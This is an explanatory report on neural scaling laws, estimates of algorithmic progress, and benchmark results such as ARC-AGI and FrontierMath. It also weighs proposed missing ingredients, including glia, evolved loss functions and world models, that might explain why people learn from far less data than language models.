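Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that the average loss followed a power law:

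loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of weights. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, whatever the starting size. Similar laws held for the amount of text and computation, and some of the trends continued as scale increased more than ten-million-fold. The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

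A company with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network and more text. Kaplan's group favoured the larger network. By its formulas, a company with ten times the computation should use about 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the development of very large models such as GPT-3. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 networks for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that weights and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in computation.

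To test this, Hoffmann's group trained a network called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights to Gopher's 280 billion, and learned from about four times as much text. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. Pearce and Song (2024) explain in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that the two groups disagreed partly because Kaplan's group didn't count the weights that represent the vocabulary, while Hoffmann's group did.

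Hoffmann's group also proposed a formula that separates the effects of size and data, where D is the number of training tokens:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with perfect prediction, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the cost of having a limited number of weights and a limited amount of text. The constants in the original paper were wrong, mainly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recalculated them from the published graphs:

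loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The third row of this table is the example network from the start of this report:

| Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.37 | 0.55 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 6 × 10²² | 2.06 | 0.25 |
| 10¹¹ | 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.93 | 0.11 |
| 10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.87 | 0.05 |

Each row takes 100 times as much computation as the one above and removes a little more than half of the remaining avoidable loss. The absolute gains get smaller, and the last step reduces the perplexity only from about 6.9 to 6.5. Every row below the first is partly an extrapolation, since the networks behind the formula had at most about 16 billion weights and were trained on at most about 500 billion tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such laws are local summaries of experiments,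 and that the slope can differ from one range to another.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps for a while, but then a more general method that can use more computation overtakes it. Chess programs beat the world champion through massive search rather than human ideas about strategy. Statistical methods for recognising speech beat methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

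If Sutton is right, an engineer who adds astrocytes to a network because brains have them is likely to be disappointed. But he generalised from cases he picked with hindsight, and his lesson applies only when a method that can use the extra computation already exists. Sutton isn't convinced that language models are the right method, and in 2025 he criticised them for imitating what people write instead of learning from their own experience.

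The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a more specific argument in 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3. According to his scaling hypothesis, once engineers have an architecture that can be scaled up, larger networks trained on more varied data will develop more sophisticated abilities by themselves, because developing them is the easiest way to keep reducing prediction error. A small network improves by learning spelling and common phrases. After that, more of its remaining errors involve facts, intentions and logic, so it has to learn something about these to improve further.

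### Better prediction without better reasoning

Gwern's argument is plausible, but a network can often predict the right word without reasoning. Suppose the text is "Anna is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carl. The shortest is". A network that infers the order of heights will predict "Carl", but so will one that has learned to repeat the last name it read, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

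The loss is also an average over every token, and few tokens require much reasoning. Suppose one in a thousand does, and a network raises the probability it gives to the correct token in those cases from 1 percent to 90 percent. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045. The last step in the table lowers the loss by about 0.06, more than 13 times as much. A network could achieve all of that reduction by learning more names and dates, and it could become much better at reasoning while its loss hardly changed.

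Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would lead to better performance on useful tasks, and noted that smooth improvement might hide abrupt changes in ability. This could happen on long problems. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete a 20-step argument without a mistake about 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed about 82 percent of the time. Researchers therefore have to test networks on problems to find out whether they can reason.

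### Tests designed to resist scaling

ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is the best-known attempt to write problems that larger networks could not solve from memory. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule. Two people who took the private test of the original version scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

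The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles, but each was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. The leading AI systems scored about 3 percent in May 2025, and the top scores passed 90 percent in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, instead tests whether a player can explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The environments are turn-based and resemble small video games without instructions (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People can solve all of them, but the best AI system at the release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

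The same announcement contains a second score for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9 percent. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and what it can keep. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that with the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed to preserve more of the model's earlier reasoning and to condense long conversations so that the model can build on them. The organisers use the 62.7 percent score to compare Astra with other models, and they don't claim that either score shows human-level general intelligence.

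FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems by professional mathematicians. It came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best score then was about 5 percent. Its publisher, Epoch AI, later found errors in 42 percent of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers and released a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The corrections can't explain much of this rise, because even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a good enough system could still have scored 58 percent.

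### Where the gains came from

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. The scaling laws describe this stage. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as calculations and programming tasks, and training makes it more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers.

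Models can also use more computation when they answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before producing each token. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can use them to produce later tokens, much as a person uses paper for long division. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to do this at length.

The original ARC-AGI puzzles suggest how much these later stages mattered. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, and GPT-4o solved only about 5 percent in 2024, even though companies had enormously increased pre-training computation. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation per puzzle. The industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 models on the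 same pre-trained network as GPT-4o. If so, nearly all of the rise from 5 percent came from what OpenAI did after pre-training, although that included practice on the public ARC-AGI puzzles.

Using 172 times as much computation raised the score by less than 12 percentage points. ARC Prize describes this pattern as typical, with longer reasoning helping less and less until the score levels off.

Better harnesses produced some of the remaining gains. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* attributes the high scores on the first two versions largely to scaffolding, another word for harnesses. In its analysis of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) highlights refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and revises it repeatedly. The two Astra scores differ by 37 percentage points because of software that manages the model's memory.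 People who thought AI lacked a proper working memory could reasonably say that this software supplies part of one, but engineers built it without any discovery about astrocytes.

### How much was computation, and how much was ideas

Several groups have tried to measure the contribution of better methods by estimating how much extra computation would have produced the same improvement. For example, a new design that reaches the old one's loss with half the computation counts as a twofold gain.

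Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, that adds up to a gain of about 22,000 times. The computation companies actually used grew about a million times over the same period. Because the two factors multiply, the fair comparison is between their logarithms:

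log 1,000,000 / (log 1,000,000 + log 22,000) = 6 / (6 + 4.34) = 58 percent

By this measure, computation accounts for slightly under two-thirds of the progress. In a more detailed analysis, Ho's group attributed 60 to 95 percent of the progress to computation, depending on which models they compared.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025. It attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute, which had grown about 5,000-fold among the top models. Methods shared across the industry had improved by a factor of 7.5. Compute mattered less away from the frontier. It explained only about a third of the differences in performance among all the models, and some companies could train small models far more efficiently than others. The data end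 before most of the gains on ARC-AGI-2.

These studies use models that companies happened to build, so it is difficult to separate the effects of better methods from those of larger budgets at the same time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to separate them by experiment. They trained small transformers with and without various improvements and compared them with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates an internal memory at each step.

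Most improvements to the transformer gave gains of less than a factor of two each. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer gave a much larger gain, which grew with the amount of computation and reached a factor of 352 when extrapolated to 2023 budgets. Hoffmann's better balance between weights and text contributed a factor of 3.7, and the other improvements included contributed 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the progress from better methods.

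This is a much larger role for the transformer than Ho's group found. They estimated a factor of about 7, with a range from 3 to 46. The figure of 352 should also be treated with caution because Gundlach's largest transformer had only 29 million weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation from such small networks "heroic", but describes the general result as probably important. Gundlach's group admits that nobody has put as much effort into scaling LSTMs as transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

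If the value of the transformer depends on computation, the credit cannot be cleanly divided between them. The transformer would have looked like a fairly modest improvement if computers had stayed as they were, and LSTMs would have made much poorer use of the computation that became available. Donald Hebb is said to have answered a question about nature and nurture by asking whether the length or the width of a rectangle contributes more to its area. The same answer seems right for the transformer and computation.

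Better training text has also contributed to progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small networks using the public designs and text collections of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better text contributed a factor of 12.0 and better designs a factor of 3.7. The designs at the start and end of this period were both transformers, so the study leaves out the change that Gundlach's group found most valuable. Patel and Han add that many design changes were useful because they stopped very large training runs from failing, a benefit that would not show up in tests on small networks.

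None of these studies properly measures reinforcement learning or computation at answer time. Gundlach's group cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it made answers more expensive. Epoch AI estimates the total improvement from better methods and data at roughly tenfold a year, but its 80 percent interval runs from 2 to 50. It also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement among the usual estimates is misleading because they measure different things.

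The record supports the moderate form of the scaling explanation better than the strong one. Computation was the largest factor in most of these estimates, but the 2020 method of pre-training ever larger networks had made little progress on ARC-AGI before companies changed how they trained and used the networks. The older method might eventually have succeeded with vastly more computation, but nobody could afford to test this. The changes were new uses of reinforcement learning and search, which were both decades old. It is not yet known whether today's methods need another such change.

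### Doubts about the scores

A model may do well on a test because its training data contained the answers. The ARC-AGI organisers guard against this by keeping the test puzzles hidden, and ARC-AGI-3 also uses hidden environments. The protection isn't perfect, since a company's servers have to receive a puzzle before its model can solve it. FrontierMath is more exposed because OpenAI paid for much of its development and has had access to many of the problems and solutions. Confidence in OpenAI's high scores therefore depends partly on trusting that it did not train on them. This trust would matter less for previously unsolved problems, but FrontierMath problems all have known answers.

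Companies can also train for a type of test without seeing the actual questions. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes an industry that builds practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. Companies could easily generate practice puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, or games like those in ARC-AGI-3. In 2025 the ARC-AGI organisers noticed that a Google model's reasoning used their code for the colours, which the prompt had not explained, so the model had evidently been trained on data in that format.

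If practice explains much of the improvement, the scores are a poor measure of general ability. But they still show that a network without glia can make such inferences, because even after practising on thousands of grid puzzles, it has to work out a rule it hasn't seen to solve a new one. Networks need more practice than people do, but that is a separate question from whether they can make these inferences at all.

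The leading systems may also already contain a new mechanism. Companies no longer publish full descriptions of their best models, so nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that GPT-6 Astra is an ordinary transformer. It could have slow memory units that resemble astrocytes. But the models whose designs are public give little reason to think a new mechanism is necessary. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a much more capable model released almost six years later, and finds that their algorithms don't look that different. DeepSeek-V3 uses a different form of attention and sends each token through only some of its weights, but it is still recognisably a transformer.

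### The transformer as a missing ingredient

People who think AI lacks an ingredient can fairly reply that the transformer was itself a missing ingredient until 2017. Someone who said in 2015 that language models needed a better way to connect distant words would have been right, and telling them to wait for larger LSTMs would have been bad advice.

Gundlach's figures give a rough idea of how bad. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they use for 2023, would do only as well as a transformer trained with 352 times less. They put the growth in training compute for notable models at 4.1 times a year, so the formula for a delay given earlier gives:

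log 352 / log 4.1 = 4.2 years

LSTMs would have been about four years behind at that point, and falling further behind as budgets grew. That is a large gap, but it isn't evidence that an LSTM could never do what a transformer does. The transformer was missing in the sense that AI was much less efficient without it.

The history therefore leaves open the architectural form of the missing-mechanism claim. Another design may yield a 352-fold gain, and like the transformer, it might look unimpressive in small experiments. The history gives less support to the biological form. The transformer came from machine translation researchers who wanted a network that could process all the words of a sentence at once, and they didn't need to know how a brain does it. Glia might suggest another such design, if one exists, but so might a problem with computer memory.

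### Forecasts of a wall

Kaplan's group made one of the earliest forecasts that progress would stop. Their equations contradicted each other at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, because the recommended amount of text grew too slowly to support the predicted loss. The group tentatively suggested that transformers might reach their best possible performance near that point, give or take a factor of ten. By 2024, Ho and colleagues put the training compute of leading models at about 10²⁵ FLOP, above the top of that range, and the models were still improving. Hoffmann's group had meanwhile shown that the problem lay largely in the recommended amount of text.

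Forecasters underestimated progress as well. In 2021 a group of 73 competitive forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 percent. Chinchilla beat that in March 2022, more than a year early. That same month the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that neural networks would need to be combined with systems that manipulate symbols. GPT-4 appeared a year later and did far better than its predecessors on most tests. Marcus was right that such models would continue to make false statements confidently. Today's systems also often write and run programs to solve problems, which is at least a step towards the combination he recommended.

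The forecast that came closest to being right was only about pre-training. In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Within months, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had produced some of the fastest gains yet. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI had problems with pre-training that it has since fixed, which suggests that engineering failures caused some of the slowdown. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research to begin in 2026.

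Forecasts of rapid success have failed too. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Several predictions that AI would hit a limit have been wrong, but that doesn't rule out a later limit, just as the failure to find the hypothetical planet Vulcan didn't show that Mercury's orbit was normal.

AI progress could also stall for reasons unrelated to a missing mechanism. Patel and Han point out that most of the public text collections they tested are selections from the same archive of the internet, and the gains from selecting more carefully are limited. Mertens and colleagues expect progress at the frontier to slow if companies can't keep increasing their computation as fast as they have. Either limit could stall AI for years before it reaches human-level reasoning, and people would probably take the stall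 as evidence that AI lacked something the brain has.

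## Where people still learn better, and which missing ingredients are proposed

AI systems now do better than most people on hard tests of mathematics and programming, but they need far more practice than anyone could fit into a lifetime. This is probably the best evidence that AI lacks something people have. Researchers have proposed several missing ingredients, few of which involve glia. Other explanations involve no missing ingredient.

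### Counting words

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the estimates Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) use in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives a higher estimate of about 350 million by college age. Language models are trained on vastly more. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calculates that a child who heard 30,000 words a day would need more than 800,000 years to hear the 9 trillion tokens used to train one of Meta's small Llama models.

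That comparison is unfair to the model in one respect, because the model also learns about tax law, organic chemistry and many languages, and no 13-year-old knows all that. A better comparison tests what a model can learn from limited data. Since 2023, the yearly BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Much of the text comes from film subtitles, children's books and recorded conversation.

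One of the tests, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. The table compares the 2023 winner with two ordinary models and counts 1.3 tokens as one word. The figures for Pythia come from *Reading Without a Reader* (2026).

| Model | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
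|---|---|---|
| BabyLM winner, small track | 10 million | 80% |
| BabyLM winner, main track | 100 million | 85% |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | about 230 billion | 80.5% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | about 1.5 trillion | 84% |

Trained on 10 million words, the BabyLM winner did about as well as Pythia did with 23,000 times as much text. The comparison is rough, because the organisers left out test sentences with rare words. They also let entrants go through the same text as often as they liked, which no child does. Still, the best entry came within about three percentage points of human performance, and the winning design was a transformer with recent refinements. Better use of known methods has therefore closed most of the gap on grammar.

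The gap is much wider for meaning. The BabyLM models needed extra training on labelled examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and without it the organisers' own models did no better than chance. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard made acceptable progress on grammar as the data grew, but slower progress on meaning and knowledge of the world. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models in the challenge scored only a few points above guessing on a test of everyday knowledge. It also describes a study of conversational hints in which models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children.

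In the competition's 2025 round, no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner on the combined score, although entries in the 10-million-word track did. The fourth challenge adds Dutch and Chinese, and its workshop should take place in late October 2026.

### Children speed up

Children also seem to get better at learning words as they go along. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say, collected repeatedly between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow with age:

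odds = constant × age^κ

If κ is 1, a month of hearing language counts as much at two years old as at one, so a child who is 10 percent older has 10 percent better odds. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at the lowest estimate, being 10 percent older multiplies the odds by 1.1^10.6, or about 2.7. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can learn a rare animal's name from a few examples.

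Frank then trained small transformers on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ was around 1, so they did not speed up even on the same kind of data that children hear.

Some of the children's acceleration may not come from learning. Frank measured the words children say, and a one-year-old may know words she can't yet pronounce. He acknowledges that the parents' reports mix vocabulary with the general ability to talk. The rest could come from better memory, faster processing, or "learning to learn", in which children use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones.

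Faster processing is the explanation most likely to involve glia, since oligodendrocytes keep insulating axons throughout childhood and insulated axons carry signals faster. But that would just be better wiring, which computers already have. Frank's result would be a stronger argument for a missing ingredient if someone found which of these changes causes the acceleration and showed that an ordinary network can't copy it.

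### Learning after training

A person in a new job keeps learning for years, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed once a company releases it. Continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring knowledge without losing what it had, remains difficult. To see why, suppose a network with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, using the weights (1, 1). It must now learn that (1, 0) should give 3. Training on the new fact alone changes only w₁, which rises to 3, and the old inputs then give 4. The weights (3, −1) would get both facts right, but training will find them only if it also includes the old fact.

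In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues measured how much a language model forgot when it learned new facts. After ordinary training, its score on a set of older questions fell by 89 percent. When they instead changed only a small part of a large memory layer, the entries that the new facts used most, the score fell by 11 percent and the model learned the new facts just as well. This engineering change greatly reduced forgetting, though learning a batch of trivia is much easier than learning a job.

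Companies mostly avoid the problem by letting a model keep notes. The ARC-AGI-3 games test this, and the best scores rose rapidly during 2026, which suggests that the gap has narrowed here too.

Tests of transfer, the use of knowledge in a new situation, also give mixed results. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, and it was right 79 percent of the time. When they asked it to name the celebrity child of each parent, it was right only 33 percent. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models handle such reversals much better when the fact is in the prompt than when they learned it in training. The models can make the inference, but they don't always store the fact in a form they can use for it.

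One BabyLM test checks which rule a model learns when two rules fit its training examples equally well. For example, the model might learn to answer yes to "The old cat slept" and no to "A cat slept". The superficial rule is that the sentence contains "the", and the grammatical rule is that it contains an adjective. The model's answer to "An old cat slept" shows which rule it learned. Neither of two models tested was close to consistent. On a scale from −1 for always following the superficial rule to 1 for always following the grammatical one, the 2023 winner scored 0.47 and Llama 2, which was trained on more data, scored 0.26.

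### Sutskever's argument from mathematics

Ilya Sutskever thinks these weaknesses have a common cause. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. Another student does nearly as well after 100 hours, and most people would expect the second student to have the better career.

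Sutskever accepts that evolution has already done most of a person's training for vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever recalls that at five, having seen little of the world, he already recognised cars well enough to drive. Mathematics and programming, however, hardly existed until recently, so evolution can't have selected people for being good at them, and people still learn them reliably from little data. He concludes that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

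Sutskever's argument works against the idea that people are born knowing some algebra, but is weaker against the idea that evolution gave them more general help. Mathematics uses language, spatial reasoning and the ability to learn from a teacher, and evolution may well have selected for all of these. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages, and kept the versions that people could learn. Any better learning principle that people have must have come from evolution too. The argument suggests that whatever people inherit is general, but doesn't show what it is.

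Sutskever has ideas about that but said he could not discuss them, so nobody else can assess them. He did discuss value functions, which estimate during a task how well it is going. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, and it learns nothing until then. With a value function, it can detect much earlier that an approach is failing, as a chess player can after losing a piece. Sutskever suspects that emotions do part of this job in people. He also thinks that a model could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly, so adding one would mainly save computation.

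Sutskever added that human neurons may "do more compute than we think". If so, a machine would need more hardware, but this is separate from the learning principle, since a learner could have a better principle, more computation per cell, or both.

### Evolved goals for learning

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, suspects that people learn better because of what the brain tries to learn. A language model has one simple loss function, which measures how badly it predicted the next token. In Patel's interview *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he suggested that evolution has built many loss functions, which apply to different parts of the brain and switch on at different ages. For example, early ones might lead a baby to seek eye contact, which makes it easier to learn from adults.

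He draws on a theory by Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who now works on AI safety. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out knowing very little, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains inborn reactions and rewards. Marblestone explains how they work together with the example of a spider:

1. An inborn visual circuit detects something small, dark and fast, and the steering subsystem makes the person flinch.
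2. Part of the learning subsystem, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active in the cortex just before.
3. The cortex has a general concept of spiders, which becomes active when the person sees a spider, reads about one or hears the word.
4. Being told "there's a spider on your back" is now enough to set off the reaction, although evolution never provided for that sentence.

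In the same way, an inborn reaction to disapproval could become attached to a fear of embarrassing oneself in front of a famous scientist. This would let a few simple rules guide learning about things that didn't exist when the rules evolved.

Marblestone's main evidence comes from surveys of cell types in the mouse brain. The steering regions have many more distinct types than the cortex, as one would expect if each inborn reaction needed its own wiring. But the hypothalamus also controls hunger, body temperature and hormones, and these jobs may need special cells whether or not those cells guide learning.

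The two researchers emphasise different halves of the theory. Byrnes thinks human ability comes mostly from the cortex's still unknown learning algorithm, and that steering matters more for what people want. He expects language models will never be able to found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If one did, it would count heavily against his view.

Marblestone's view is harder to refute, partly because he holds it cautiously. He doesn't strongly claim that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, and he points out that they learned language without needing eye contact. A fair test would train identical networks on a child's experience, some with one simple loss and others with a series of specialised losses. If the specialised losses didn't reduce the amount of data needed, his proposal would look much less likely. BabyLM entrants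 have often tried the related idea of presenting easy text first, usually with little success, but that changes the order of the training text rather than the loss.

### World models, symbols and glia

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks the problem is that language models learn to predict words. He wants systems that watch the world and predict in abstract terms what will happen next. Such a system might predict that a pushed glass will fall off the table without predicting the shape of every splinter. It could then plan by predicting the results of different actions. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. The model could then control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it often picked up an object and put it in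 the right place.

If systems trained mainly on text learned to handle unfamiliar physical tasks as quickly as people do, LeCun would be wrong about what they lack. His case would also be weaker if world models needed as much experience to learn each new skill as other networks do.

Marblestone raises a related possibility, that the cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part instead of always predicting what comes next. This has been tested on a small scale with text. The strongest models in the 2025 BabyLM challenge came from a design that can learn both to predict the next token and to fill in blanks. A version that spent half its training filling in blanks got a combined score of 43.5, and a version that spent 6 percent got 43.4. At this scale, at least, the extra practice made almost no difference.

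Gary Marcus thinks networks need built-in machinery for symbols and rules. In the rule "to make a plural, add s to x", x can stand for any regular noun, including one the speaker has never heard before. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old babies about two minutes of three-syllable sequences with a pattern such as "ga ti ti". The babies could then tell that pattern from a different one, even when every syllable was new. The simple networks of the time couldn't do this, because their learning was tied to particular syllables.

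The best evidence against Marcus is a 2023 study by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni. They trained a transformer with no built-in machinery for symbols on a long series of small invented languages, and it learned to combine new words according to new rules about as well as people did. It still failed on kinds of combination that its training hadn't covered.

None of these proposals involves glia. When Patel asked how much the brain's cellular machinery adds to what synapses do, Marblestone replied that most of it probably carries out steps that are easy for a computer, such as finding a weight and changing it. He mentioned one exception, cells in the cerebellum that seem to store a time delay internally. The AI researchers who do name glia, such as Kozachkov and Krotov, mostly already build brain-inspired networks. The leading AI companies have not publicly named glia as what their systems lack.

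Glia would fit best in continual learning. Astrocytes in mice seem to help stabilise important memories over several days, and a similar mechanism could help a network that forgets old facts when it learns new ones. The astrocytes that make a zebrafish give up also resemble a very simple value function, since they track how badly things are going. But Lin and colleagues reduced forgetting without copying astrocytes, and engineers have used value functions for decades.

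Researchers could test this with little compute under the BabyLM rules by training matching networks with and without astrocyte-like units on 100 million words, then checking whether the units reduce the data needed or the amount forgotten. They could also block astrocyte signals in mice while the mice learn one task after another. If the mice forgot no more than usual, the best argument that glia explain this gap would fail.

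### Explanations that need no new ingredient

If evolution served as an earlier round of training, its results had to fit in the genome. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Recording even one bit per synapse for a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 17,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have passed on a trained network the way a company copies a model's weights, but it could have passed on a good layout, a good learning rule and perhaps a few thousand inborn reactions. Those would be ingredients in Marblestone's sense, so this explanation is less of an alternative to his than it first appears.

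Another possibility is that children have much more data than a count of words suggests. LeCun has made a rough calculation of this. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

Ten trillion tokens of text, at about three bytes each, come to 3 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this measure the child has had more data than the language model. But much of the child's data is repetitive, because a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason well, so vision can't be essential. Adding pictures has not helped in BabyLM so far. Warstadt and colleagues found that entries that could use other kinds of data tended to do worse than those limited to a tenth as much text. Current networks may be bad at combining pictures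 and words, which would be another gap between them and children.

Models do learn efficiently from their prompts. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and some sample sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model could then translate into Kalamang nearly as well as a person who had studied the same material, though it was worse at translating from Kalamang. A trained model is arguably closer to an educated adult than to a newborn, and by that comparison it learns new material fast. But Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that a mechanism behind this kind of learning appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, many times what a child hears, and their own small models didn't develop the ability reliably. A model also loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless something saves it.

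More computation can replace some data. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. They estimated that training larger networks for longer, preventing them from memorising the text, and averaging the predictions of several networks could together match a standard method that had about five times as much data. A fivefold reduction in data is useful but small compared with a gap of thousands. In the text-only tracks of the 2025 BabyLM challenge, entries that used more computation did not generally score higher.

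If evolution, richer experience and better use of computation each explained a factor of ten in the data gap, together they would explain a factor of a thousand. No one has measured the effects of the first two well enough to know whether they are that large. The data gap is therefore weaker evidence of an unknown mechanism than Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds, because researchers can't yet subtract what the known causes contribute.

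### What experts believe, and what they stand to gain

Many AI researchers doubt that scaling will be enough. A March 2025 report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, included a survey of 475 people. Of those who answered the question, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The respondents were volunteers, and about two-thirds worked at universities, so they may not represent the whole field, let alone the companies that build the largest models.

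The wording matters too, because someone who expects today's networks to succeed after a few more improvements like the transformer could tick "unlikely", since those improvements aren't part of current approaches. The answers are therefore evidence against the strong form of the scaling explanation, but little evidence for or against the moderate form. They also don't show what respondents thought was missing. Respondents answered before most of the progress on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, which might have changed some minds.

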